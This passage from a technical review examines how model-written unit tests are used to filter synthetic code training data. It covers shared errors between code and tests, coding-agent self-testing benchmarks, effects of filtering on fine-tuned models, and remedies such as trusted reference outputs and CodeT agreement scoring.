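Shared errors of this kind raise b. Suppose wrong code passes 20% of the time when the tests don't repeat its mistake, and always passes when they do. If the tests repeat the mistake in a quarter of cases, then b = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. With c = 0.5 and a = 0.6 as before, only 60% of the kept code is now correct, down from 75%. If the tests repeat the mistake half the time, b reaches 0.6, the same as a, and the filter no longer improves the data. These figures keep a at 0.6, but a also falls if correct solutions to the same question have to pass the faulty tests.

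More tests from the same model don't solve this. They catch more wrong code, but they still pass code whose mistake they repeat, so b cannot fall below the fraction of wrong code with such mistakes.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives some evidence on how often two attempts by a model go wrong in the same way. Models translated programming tasks into formal specifications, which are logical statements of what a program must do, and the researchers compared pairs of wrong specifications for the same task. The two had the same wrong meaning in about 25% of pairs on HumanEval+ and about 10% on LiveCodeBench. This gives only a rough idea of the overlap between wrong code and wrong tests, because a specification is not a set of tests.

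Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, measured the overlap more directly with problems from the contest site AtCoder. They ran models' solutions on the official tests and on two other sets. For the first set, a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs. For the second, it wrote only the inputs, and a correct solution supplied the outputs.

Pass rates were up to 40% higher on the first set than on the official tests, but at most 5% higher on the second. Poor inputs would inflate pass rates on both sets, so most of the inflation on the first must come from the outputs. The models wrote wrong outputs that matched the results of their own wrong code. On some of the hardest problems, a model that never solved the problem still passed all its own tests.

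This seems to conflict with the audit by Gureja and colleagues and with Sion and April's study, in which missing cases were the main fault. The difference is probably due to the difficulty of the tasks. A capable model rarely gets the expected output of a simple function wrong, so the faults in its tests are mostly missing cases. On a contest problem that it cannot solve, it cannot work out the right output either, and the output it writes tends to follow the same mistaken reasoning as its code.

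Zhang and colleagues also found that wrong solutions from models tended to fail the same official tests, especially when they came from the same model. People's wrong solutions varied much more in which tests they failed. This matters for pipelines that sample many solutions to a question, because if one wrong solution gets past the tests, other samples with the same mistake will too.

### Writing the tests after the code

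A model is more likely to repeat its mistakes in the tests if it has already written the faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, July 2026) measured this effect in five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers first had each model write ten solutions to every task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a set of harder tasks that use many software libraries. They discarded correct solutions and those that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they chose the remaining solution whose error was hardest to detect. They then asked the same model to write tests both in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

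A fault counted as found if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. Tests that models wrote after seeing the faulty code found about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without seeing it. The drop was statistically significant for all five models.

Konstantinou and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step, or to check and correct its tests, produced more tests but did not offset the harm of showing it the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its work and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set found more faults. Coverage was above 95% in nearly every condition, so the tests were running the faulty lines even when they missed the faults.

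The expected outputs are a more likely explanation. Konstantinou and colleagues separately counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty code and the correct code gave different results. Tests written from the description alone often used such inputs less than the other tests did, but still found the most faults. This suggests that the models that had seen the code often picked a revealing input but wrote an expected output that missed the fault. The researchers did not check the expected outputs, so they offer this only as the probable cause.

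*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a model mistakes the behaviour of faulty code for what the programmer intended and writes tests that confirm it. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, giving the models the task description along with the code improved fault detection by only 1.9 points on average, which may mean that the models made little use of the description.

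SelfCodeAlign uses the riskier order. In Code Llama's recipe, the model writes the tests from the question alone, so the code can't influence them, but the model's own misunderstandings still can. In the July study, tests written without the code still missed three quarters of the faults, although the researchers had selected faults that are hard to find.

Repair loops can also leave the code and the tests with matching mistakes. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that can revise both the code and the tests after a failed run. In most of the agent's failures, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. Each revision had made the code and tests more consistent with each other, but neither had come closer to meeting the task's requirements.

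### Tests by current coding agents

Most evidence from late 2026 comes from coding agents working on whole projects. These agents aren't producing training data, but they check their own code with their own tests, as the pipelines do. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces BOBA-Bench, a benchmark built from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent receives 20 consecutive requests to change a project, and hidden tests written by the project's developers check each change.

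In one experiment, four models wrote sets of tests using only the description of a request. The researchers ran the tests on the developers' correct code and on wrong code for the same request. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Test sets that passed the correct code | Test sets that failed wrong code | Projects with wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% (1.0–28.9%) | 7 |
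| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% (42.5–92.7%) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% (23.3–78.3%) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% (67.0–97.5%) | 20 |

In the formula, a is the first column and b is 100% minus the second. If half of the solutions were correct to start with, 72% of those kept by a strict filter using GLM-5.2's tests would be correct. With Claude Fable 5's tests, 39% would be correct, which is worse than using no filter.

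Those two results are weak evidence. The wrong code came from only 7 to 20 projects per model, because the researchers could use only projects where the model had produced a wrong version. The intervals are very wide, and the projects on which a model fails are presumably the ones it finds hard to test. The first column is more reliable because it draws on far more projects. It suggests that these models' complete test sets reject correct code about half the time or more when the task is a change to a real project.

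Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether models could find mistakes by reviewing finished code. Ten models each judged 2,180 implementations, half of them correct and half wrong, and could write and run tests while doing so. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all GPT models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. These three accepted wrong code more often when it was their own (68% to 82%) than when other models had written it (37% to 52%).

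This experiment also gives a larger sample of model-written tests. The researchers paired each wrong implementation with a correct one of the same request by the same model. In only 2% to 13% of about 1,090 pairs, depending on the reviewer, did the wrong version fail the reviewer's tests and the correct one pass. The agent that wrote each wrong version had already missed its mistakes, so they were harder to catch than average.

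When agents worked through the requests alone, passing their own tests barely predicted whether they would pass the hidden ones. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions. The overall rate includes the submissions that followed a passing run, so the others must have failed slightly more often, about 9% of the time, which is still a small difference.

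In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a project in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. In a comparison of attempts at the same stage, 52.9% passed the hidden tests when the agent's last test run had succeeded and 47.9% when it had failed. In 239 stages, the agent's tests covered every listed requirement and passed, but the code still failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread description accounted for 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or partial implementation for 24.3%.

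Hidden tests are sometimes wrong too. In *FeatureArc*, hidden tests that could not compile caused 18.1% of the stage failures, often because the agent had used a different name or data type from the one the tests required. In BOBA-Bench, model judges traced 795 of 4,787 failures to a hidden test that was stricter than the description or contradicted it. Some apparent false passes were therefore correct code.

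Comparisons made at the end of an agent's work also understate the value of testing. By then the agent has usually fixed the mistakes its tests exposed, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones the tests could not find. When a filter runs tests on unrepaired code, the easy mistakes are all still there to be caught.

### What imperfect tests still catch

Common-mode failure hides only the mistakes that a model makes in both the code and the tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that the models in *Coding Triangle* did not pass all of their own tests. A model can make a mistake in a function and still work out the right output for a particular input, especially a simple one. Running the code also catches slips that involve no misunderstanding, such as a misspelt name or a loop that stops one step early.

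By the same formula, a filter improves the data whenever a is larger than b, even if both rates are poor. For example, if 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones pass, a set that was half correct becomes 75% correct. The filter also discards 70% of the correct solutions, but a developer who can easily generate more may accept that.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, showed that many unreliable tests can be useful together. They had one model write many solutions to each problem and another write many tests, then chose the solution that passed the most tests. With tests from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the accuracy of a small Llama model on HumanEval+ from 53.6% to 72.0%, and that of GPT-4o mini from 83.0% to 85.5%.

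This method doesn't require a solution to pass every test. A test with a wrong expected output may lower every correct solution's score by one point, but a correct solution can still rank first if it passes most of the other tests. Under a filter with τ = 1, the same test would eliminate every correct solution. Accuracy rose with the number of tests, and the gain was largest on the harder problems.

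Counting passed tests has the same weakness as taking a majority vote on answers. If many tests contain the same mistake as a wrong solution, that solution wins. In one of Ma and colleagues' settings, accuracy fell as they sampled more solutions. They relate this to an earlier finding that very large samples can include wrong solutions that mislead the checker.

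## What filtering does to the trained model

Filtering out wrong answers also changes which questions a dataset contains, so it does not always produce a better model. Researchers measure the effect by fine-tuning copies of one base model on differently filtered versions of a dataset and comparing the copies' benchmark scores.

Wei and colleagues did this for SelfCodeAlign, and *OpenCodeInstruct* reports a similar comparison. Two more comparisons come from work on reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for programming-contest problems. In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested many ways of preparing reasoning data for maths, code and science. The table shows the percentage of benchmark problems that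 each trained model solved at the first attempt, with the number of training examples in brackets.

| | Wei and colleagues | *OpenCodeInstruct* | Ahmad and colleagues | Guha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | CodeQwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Benchmark | HumanEval+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
| Source of the tests | The model itself | A larger Qwen model | The contest dataset | GPT-4o-mini |
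| Held fixed | Task-writing method; size, except in the larger random set | Size | Size of the two filtered sets | Size |
| Random or unfiltered | 61.6 (15,600); 61.6 (27,700) | 77.8 (500,000) | 54.1 (445,618) | 38.5 (16,000) |
| Only failing answers | 57.9 (15,600) | 75.3 (500,000) | 52.3 (151,251) | – |
| Only passing answers | 65.2 (15,600) | 78.4 (500,000) | 47.0 (151,251) | 36.0 (16,000) |
| Top score from a model judge | – | 80.5 (500,000) | – | – |

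Before fine-tuning, CodeQwen1.5-7B solved 45.7% of HumanEval+. Training it on randomly chosen answers, only 24% of which passed their tests, raised this to 61.6%, and adding another 12,100 such answers made no difference. Training it on failing answers raised the score to 57.9%. Training it on only passing answers gave a score 3.6 points higher than random selection, or six more problems out of 164. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on passing answers, perhaps because fine-tuning mainly taught the base model how to respond to an instruction. Some correct answers may also have failed because their tests were faulty.

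Wei and colleagues also trained one copy of CodeQwen1.5-7B on its own answers that passed the tests, and another on unfiltered answers to the same 74,000 tasks from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The first copy scored 67.1% and the second 65.9%. They conclude that a weaker model with more checking can supply better training answers, but the difference is only two problems. The model may also learn more easily from text in its own style.

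The gain in *OpenCodeInstruct* is much smaller. Training on passing answers beat random selection by 0.6 points on HumanEval+, about one problem, and by 0.3 points on MBPP+. Training on answers that had failed all their tests gave clearly worse results on HumanEval+ but only slightly worse results on MBPP+.

In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, training on wrong solutions led to a LiveCodeBench score 5.3 points higher than training on correct ones, a gap equivalent to about 15 of the benchmark's 279 problems. Each score averages 64 runs, so luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. On CodeContests, the scores were almost the same, at 15.5% for wrong solutions and 15.3% for correct ones. Training on the unfiltered set gave the best results on both benchmarks, but that set was also almost three times as large.

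Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a test for every answer that contained Python code and removed the answers that failed. Answers without Python stayed in the data. A model trained on the filtered set scored lower than one trained on a random sample of the same size on LiveCodeBench and two other contest benchmarks.

### Choosing an answer or dropping a question

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the filters affect the questions differently. SelfCodeAlign generates several answers to a question and keeps one that passes. The *OpenCodeInstruct* experiment started with one answer per question, so removing a failed answer also removed the question.

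Suppose each answer has an 80% chance of passing on 500 easy questions and a 20% chance on 500 hard ones. If a pipeline generates one answer per question and drops the failures, it keeps 400 easy questions and 100 hard ones, so the share of hard questions falls from 50% to 20%. If it generates ten answers per question and keeps one that passes, it keeps nearly all the easy questions and 89% of the hard ones (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so hard questions make up 47% of the data.

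Writing several answers helps only if the pipeline limits how many it keeps. If it kept every passing answer in this example, each easy question would appear about eight times and each hard question about twice, so hard questions would again make up only 20% of the examples. Ahmad and colleagues kept every passing solution, from an average of about 34 per question. They compared the two filtered sets and found that the wrong solutions belonged to harder questions than the correct ones.

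Faulty tests can't easily explain the advantage of the wrong solutions. The tests came with the contest problems, and the dataset's developers had derived many of them from known correct solutions. The advantage must come mostly from the questions or from the reasoning that accompanied the code. A solution can contain thousands of words of useful reasoning and still end in a program that fails, and fine-tuning trains the model on all of that text.

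*OpenCodeInstruct* gives the same explanation for its own small gain, arguing that filtering improved correctness but removed unique questions, some of which had correct answers. The dataset's pass rates suggest another reason. They cluster at the extremes, with many solutions passing all ten tests and many passing none. The paper attributes the perfect scores to a model's tendency to agree with its own solutions, and the zeros to wrong tests and to code that would not run, for example because it exceeded the time limit. If this is right, a perfect score is weak evidence that code is correct, and a zero may reflect bad tests. The random sample also had little room for improvement, because its solutions already passed 72.4% of their tests on average.

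SelfCodeAlign's filter also removes tasks. Only 15,600 of the 27,700 tasks had a passing answer, and these were presumably the easier ones. The random set of 15,600 was drawn from all the tasks, since only 24% of its answers passed. About 43% would have passed if the set had contained only tasks with a passing answer. So training on the passing answers produced the better model even though their tasks were probably easier.

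### Passing and failing answers to the same problems

Gureja and colleagues collected two solutions to each problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, to separate the effect of the answers from that of the questions. They trained Command 7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, separately on about 41,000 examples of each kind. The passing solutions raised the average score across six benchmarks 3 points more than the failing ones did.

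The passing solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, while the failing ones passed 5%. Broken tests probably did not cause most of the failures, because another solution to the same problem had passed most of the tests. The experiment leaves out problems that the teacher model, DeepSeek-V3, always solved or never solved, so it provides little evidence about the hardest ones.

Gureja and colleagues also trained models on human and synthetic solutions to the same set of problems. The models trained on synthetic solutions scored within a point of those trained on human solutions. Whether a person or a model wrote the solutions therefore mattered less here than whether the solutions passed the tests.

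The choice of problems had a larger effect. In another experiment, a model trained on 40% hard, 40% medium and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher on average than one trained on 20% hard, 40% medium and 40% easy problems. To find enough hard problems, the researchers had to accept any solution that passed at least 60% of its tests.

This gain is twice the difference between passing and failing answers, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different data. The difficulty scores came from a model, Command A, which was given both the problem and its solution, so some of the problems it rated as hard may only have had long or complicated solutions.

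Guha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered questions before generating any answers. Their best method for code was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult, which raised average performance by about 6% over random selection. But drawing questions from more sources didn't help. A mixture of the two best code sources averaged 27.3% on the code benchmarks, compared with 20.8% for a mixture of 16. The added variety brought in weaker questions, so a filter does the most damage when it removes hard, well-written ones.

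Questions can be useful even when nobody can check their answers. The first large OpenThoughts dataset included mathematical proofs, which a program can't verify by comparing a final number. When Guha and colleagues removed the proof questions, the trained model's average score fell from 41.9% to 39.4%. Part of the drop may be due to having less data.

### More tests and better tests

In their main experiments, Gureja and colleagues kept a solution only if it passed all its tests (τ = 1). Each training run used 70,000 synthetic examples, 70,000 existing contest examples and a small amount of material unrelated to code. They repeated each run three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

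The average score rose by 3 points when solutions had to pass two tests instead of one, but requiring three or four tests lowered it again. Each added test also reduced the share of hard problems in the dataset. The datasets were the same size, so the decline did not come from having fewer examples.

Filtering can shift the training data toward easy problems even if every solution is correct. Suppose a generated test has a wrong expected output 2% of the time for an easy problem and 20% of the time for a hard one. With one test, the filter keeps 98% of the easy problems and 80% of the hard ones. With four tests, it keeps 92% of the easy problems (0.98⁴) but only 41% of the hard ones (0.8⁴). In practice, hard problems also have more wrong solutions, which the filter should remove, so both causes reduce the share of hard problems in the data.

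Improving the tests worked better than adding more of the same kind. Gureja and colleagues compared three prompts for writing tests. The simplest contained only the problem. The second added a solution and the first set of tests, and asked for tests of edge cases and other logic that the first set had missed. The third included several solutions and asked for tests that at least one of them would fail.

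Changing from the first prompt to the second raised the average score by 3 points, and changing to the third added one more, bringing the model to 7 points above its score before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the simplest tests had therefore gained only about 3 points. The better tests roughly doubled that gain, while the original pool of problems and the amount of training data stayed the same.

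The researchers also had several models write the tests, keeping the number and complexity of the tests the same. This raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but lowered them by 1 point in Python and 0.1 in JavaScript. Using several models may therefore help more in some languages than in others, although differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

### How strict the pass threshold should be

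Lowering the pass threshold is another way to keep hard problems. Gureja and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1 (a perfect score), again with 70,000 synthetic examples each. For most programming languages, thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the best results.

The benefit of lowering τ depends on the tests. The researchers measured this on LBPP, a benchmark of about 160 problems in each of four languages, which its developers made harder than similar benchmarks. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.7 reduced the score by half a point with tests from the simplest prompt, but raised it by a point with tests from the second prompt and by less with tests from the third.

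The table shows why weak and strong tests could behave so differently. It uses the earlier example, in which half of the solutions are correct and each of five tests has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct one. It assumes that the tests are independent, and that a weak test exposes wrong code 30% of the time and a strong test 70% of the time.

| Tests | Passes required | Correct code kept | Wrong code kept | Share of kept code that is correct |
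|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 of 5 | 77% | 17% | 82% |
| Weak | 4 of 5 | 98% | 53% | 65% |
| Strong | 5 of 5 | 77% | 0.2% | Over 99% |
| Strong | 4 of 5 | 98% | 3% | 97% |

Whether the tests are weak or strong, allowing code to fail one test recovers almost all of the correct code that a faulty test would have rejected. With weak tests, this also lets in half of the wrong code, but with strong tests the data stays nearly as clean as before. Real tests often share mistakes, so the actual gains will be smaller.

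Code that fails one test can be useful for training even when the code is wrong. A function that mishandles an empty list may be correct for every other input, and a model can learn the method from it. But training on that function will also make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

These effects are small compared with those of the problem mix, and the best threshold will depend on the pipeline. Lowering the threshold also doesn't help when all of a problem's tests call the function by the wrong name.

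### Model judges as an alternative

A model judge can replace the test filter or select answers alongside it. For *OpenCodeInstruct*, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which had also written the solutions and the tests, scored each solution from 1 to 5 on whether it met the requirements, whether its logic was correct, and whether it considered edge cases. The model trained on solutions with top marks on all three scored 80.5% on HumanEval+, 2.7 points higher than with randomly selected solutions and 2.1 higher than with solutions selected by the test filter. It also scored highest on HumanEval, MBPP and MBPP+.

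This is surprising, given how often models approve their own mistakes. The judge also scored passing code only slightly higher than failing code, with an average of 4.53 for solutions that passed every test and 4.22 for those that failed every test. According to the paper, the judge had an advantage because it could approve code that failed for reasons unrelated to its quality. It would therefore have kept some good questions with bad tests. It may also have favoured clear questions and readable code, which could help training even if the judge often missed errors.

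In Gureja and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each read several attempts at a problem and picked one they considered correct. Choosing between attempts kept more of the problems in the data. Both judges produced better training sets than the simplest tests did, and about as good as those produced by the tests from the second prompt. The two judges' datasets had 49% of their examples in common, but each shared only about a third with the dataset selected by the tests. The judges and the tests evidently accept different kinds of solution, so combining them might recover more good code, though Gureja and colleagues did not test this.

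The results for maths are mixed. When Guha and colleagues used a GPT model to verify answers, the trained model averaged 61.4% on maths benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on a random selection of the same size. But in a test on their earlier dataset, filtering with a judge worked better than filtering with a rule-based program that compared final answers with the known ones. The model trained on the judge's 114,000 examples scored 44.0% on AIME 2025, a maths contest for US high-school students, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on the program's 83,000. Both the difference in dataset size and the difficulty of recognising equivalent mathematical expressions by rule could have contributed to this gap.

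### One attempt or a hundred

Most of these experiments measure pass@1. But some users can run many attempts and keep one that works, and they care more about how many problems the model can solve at least once. Researchers call this coverage and measure it as pass@k with a large k.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, September 2026) tested how a correctness filter affects pass@1 and pass@100. To make a model's answers more varied, the researchers have it write five solutions to a problem in sequence, each time showing it the earlier solutions and asking for a different approach. They then fine-tune the model on all five solutions, using only the problem as the prompt for each. Without any filter, this raised pass@100 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 85.1% to 96.0% on HumanEval+, while pass@1 fell from 75.7% to 73.5%.

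In the filtering experiment, the model was trained on half of each benchmark's problems and tested on the other half. One version of the model was trained on every solution, and the other only on solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. The third benchmark, DS-1000, contains a thousand data-science tasks.

| Benchmark | Solutions kept by the filter | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@100 (points) |
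|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 276 of 410 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| MBPP+ | 586 of 945 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| DS-1000 | 689 of 2,500 | +1.6 | +3.2 |

Filtering raised pass@1 on all three benchmarks. It also raised pass@100 on DS-1000, but had no clear effect on pass@100 for HumanEval+ or MBPP+, where the 95% confidence intervals include zero.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem at each attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If training on correct answers doubles the rate to 10%, pass@1 for that problem rises by 5 points but pass@100 hardly changes. To raise pass@100, training has to help with problems the model almost never solves, and the filter has few correct answers to keep for those. On DS-1000, nearly three quarters of the unfiltered solutions were wrong, so removing them may have helped enough to raise pass@100 too.

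Fithian and colleagues did not replace the solutions they removed, so the filtered model trained on fewer examples and fewer problems, and for fewer steps. This makes its better pass@1 more convincing, since a smaller dataset would more likely have lowered its score. But the experiment can't show exactly how much the wrong answers mattered, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind per benchmark.

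### Wrong answers with useful reasoning

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in May that wrong answers also helped a model learn mathematics. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of a model that wrote far more than it needed to. They had the model answer 1,000 problems. They then cut its reasoning down to the part a simpler model needed to reach the answer, and trained the original model on the shortened reasoning.

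A model trained on all 1,000 examples scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another school maths contest. A model trained on only the 421 examples with correct answers scored 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong solutions can still teach a model how to break down a problem, check intermediate results and correct itself. They also found that the filter had removed many long solutions, which tended to belong to difficult problems, similar to the loss of hard questions in the code experiments.

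The evidence is weak, however. The unfiltered set had more than twice as many examples as the filtered one, and there was no random set of 421 examples to show the effect of size alone. Both trained models also scored much lower than the original model's 73.3% on AIME 2025, although they used far less text. On HMMT 2025, the original model scored 40.0%, which was between the scores of the two trained models.

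Chance may also account for much of the gap. Each contest has only 30 problems, and every score in this comparison corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests a single attempt at each. The main results in *Hint Tuning* average 16 attempts. They include a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose original scores closely match those in the filtering comparison. With the full method, it scores 59.4% on AIME 2025 and 32.7% on HMMT 2025. The HMMT score is about 20 points below the 53.3% in the filtering comparison, a difference as large as the apparent benefit of keeping the wrong answers.

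The experiment by Ahmad and colleagues is much stronger evidence that wrong solutions with reasoning can be useful, because it used equal amounts of data and many more test runs. But its correct and wrong solutions were for different questions. A better test would compare correct and wrong reasoning on the same hard problems, as Gureja and colleagues did for ordinary code.

### Larger models and repeated rounds

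Nearly all these experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The main exception is by Guha and colleagues, who trained models of two sizes on the first OpenThoughts dataset, with and without verification of the answers. The verification compared maths answers with known ones and ran unit tests on the code. The table shows average percentage scores across maths, code and science benchmarks.

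| Model size | Verified data | Unverified data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5 | 62.1 |

Filtering lowered the smaller model's score by 3.1 points and raised the larger one's by 2.4. The same reversal appeared on the code benchmarks alone. Perhaps the smaller model still had much to learn about the general form of long reasoning, which a model can learn even from wrong solutions, while the larger model gained more from accurate content. With only two model sizes, the reversal could have another cause, and the result doesn't establish that filtering becomes more useful as models grow.

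Guha and colleagues dropped answer filtering for the third version of the dataset. They had tested several filters by applying each to 63,200 generated answers and training a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of those left. In maths, no filter beat random selection. In code and science, some filters beat it, but training on all 63,200 answers worked about as well, so the researchers saw no reason to discard any. They based this decision on tests of the smaller model, the size at which verification had done harm.

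It is also unclear how the results apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. Their answers contain fewer errors, so a filter has less to remove. But developers give them harder tasks, and good tests for those tasks are more difficult to write. Gureja and colleagues note that they studied only fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and that pass@1 does not measure whether code is readable, efficient or easy to maintain.

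Filtering may matter more when a model is trained repeatedly on its own answers. The experiments here each trained a model once on a fixed set of answers, and Fithian and colleagues say their single cycle does not show whether the method would remain stable over several cycles. In Zhang's experiment on school maths, unchecked answers did harm only in later rounds. If errors in generated code build up in the same way, a comparison after one round will understate the value of a filter.

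## Making the tests more independent and more demanding

Language models are usually better at proposing test inputs than at working out the right outputs. One remedy for wrong expected outputs is to have the model write only the inputs and to compute the outputs with a program known to be correct.

### Expected outputs from trusted code

Suppose a developer has a correct leap-year function. The model proposes 2024 and 1900 as inputs, and running the function gives True for 2024 and False for 1900, even if the model would have given the wrong answer for 1900.

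Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Instruct*, built a fine-tuning dataset this way.

1. They collected 126,000 correct Python solutions that people had written to nearly 8,000 contest problems.
2. ChatGPT read each solution and wrote an instruction, a tidier version of the code, and a fixed number of test inputs. It produced all three for 92,000 solutions.
3. A program ran the original solution on the inputs and recorded the outputs. It discarded inputs that caused an error, which left at least one test for 69,000 solutions.
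4. The tidier version stayed only if it passed all of these tests, as 54,000 did.
5. A ROUGE-L filter removed similar instructions, leaving 40,000 pairs.

The tidying was necessary because contest programmers often squeeze several steps into one line and use meaningless variable names. The tests caught cases where the tidying changed what the code did, and more than a fifth of the tidied programs failed at least one test.

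These tests compare two programs, so they do not check whether the instruction describes the code correctly. If ChatGPT describes a correct leap-year function as one that finds years divisible by 4, the tidied code can still match the original and pass. The method also doesn't supply missing test cases, so the model still has to generate inputs such as the year 1900.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 Self-Instruct examples plus 10,000 of their own. It solved 48.2% of HumanEval, compared with 45.1% when the extra 10,000 examples also came from Self-Instruct. But they had sorted their examples by the number of surviving tests, assuming that easier tasks keep more tests. Without this sorting, the score was 44.4%. They also trained no model on untested pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the computed outputs contributed.

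### A second program in another language

Most generated tasks have no trusted solution to compare against, so a developer can have a model solve each task in two programming languages and keep the example if the results match.

Singh, Kanade and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study of validating synthetic data for formula generation*, checked model-written descriptions of spreadsheet formulas in three ways. They took 7,833 formulas from public Excel workbooks and had GPT-4 describe each one in words. In the first check, GPT-4 wrote a Python program from the description, and the researchers compared its results with the formula's. In the second, GPT-4 predicted the results without running any code. In the third, it read the description and the formula and judged whether they matched.

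The table shows the percentage of 139 formula tasks that each model solved within five attempts.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36 | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| All descriptions | 7,833 | 32 | 29 | 16 | 8 |
| Python results matched | 4,095 | 41 | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| Predicted results matched | 2,266 | 35 | 28 | 17 | 6 |
| Judged accurate | 5,246 | 40 | 30 | 14 | 9 |

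GPT-4 got worse when fine-tuned on unchecked descriptions and better when fine-tuned on those that passed the Python check. For the other models, results differed between datasets by a few tasks at most. The model judge did almost as well as the Python check. All three checks also removed harder examples. The full set used 122 Excel functions, but the formulas that passed the Python check used only 95, partly because some functions have no easy Python equivalent.

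A year later, *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages* (McKenna, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write the formulas as well. GPT-4o received the documentation of an Excel function and a table from Wikipedia, and wrote a question, an explanation and a formula. The pipeline discarded formulas that did not run. GPT-4o then answered the same question in Python, and the pipeline kept the example if the two results agreed, which happened about half the time.

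The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,440 examples that had passed this check and, separately, on 6,440 that had only run without error. Its accuracy on questions about Wikipedia tables rose from 47.0% to 54.9% with the checked examples and to 52.1% with the others. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the second program, but the check added 2.8 points with the same number of examples.

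The check works because models have seen far more Python than Excel formulas, and a mistake specific to Excel is unlikely to recur in Python, but a misreading of the question can recur in any language. Differences between languages can also cause false rejections. Excel counts positions from 1 and Python from 0, so two correct programs may give different numbers for the same row, and McKenna and colleagues had to write rules to treat such results as equal.

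*DuET* (2026) works out an expected output in two ways without using a second language. It runs generated code and has a model trace the same computation step by step, then combines the results in a weighted vote.

### Scoring code and tests by their agreement

A pipeline may have many solutions and many tests for a question without knowing which of either are correct. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, score them together. They run every solution on every test and put solutions that pass exactly the same tests in one group. Each group then receives the score

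score = (number of solutions in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

and CodeT picks a solution from the group with the highest score.

Suppose the task is to return the square of a number. Two solutions multiply the number by itself, and a third wrongly doubles it. The model has written five tests, and two of them have wrong expected outputs.

| Test | The two squaring solutions | The doubling solution |
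|---|---|---|
| `square(3) == 9` | Pass | Fail |
| `square(2) == 4` | Pass | Pass |
| `square(0) == 0` | Pass | Pass |
| `square(1) == 2` | Fail | Pass |
| `square(5) == 10` | Fail | Pass |

The squaring solutions score 2 × 3 = 6, and the doubling solution scores 1 × 4 = 4. Choosing the solution that passed the most tests would have picked the doubling solution, which is wrong. A filter that required a solution to pass all five tests would have dropped the question.

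The rule assumes that the model samples solutions and tests independently, and that wrong solutions rarely agree with one another. Wrong solutions did agree on one HumanEval task, which was to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. An early OpenAI model, code-cushman-001, wrote 61 correct solutions that passed 218 tests, and 30 wrong ones that passed 226. The wrong solutions accepted numbers equal to the threshold, and so did some of the tests. The correct group still scored higher, 13,298 (61 × 218) against 6,780 (30 × 226), because it had about twice as many solutions.

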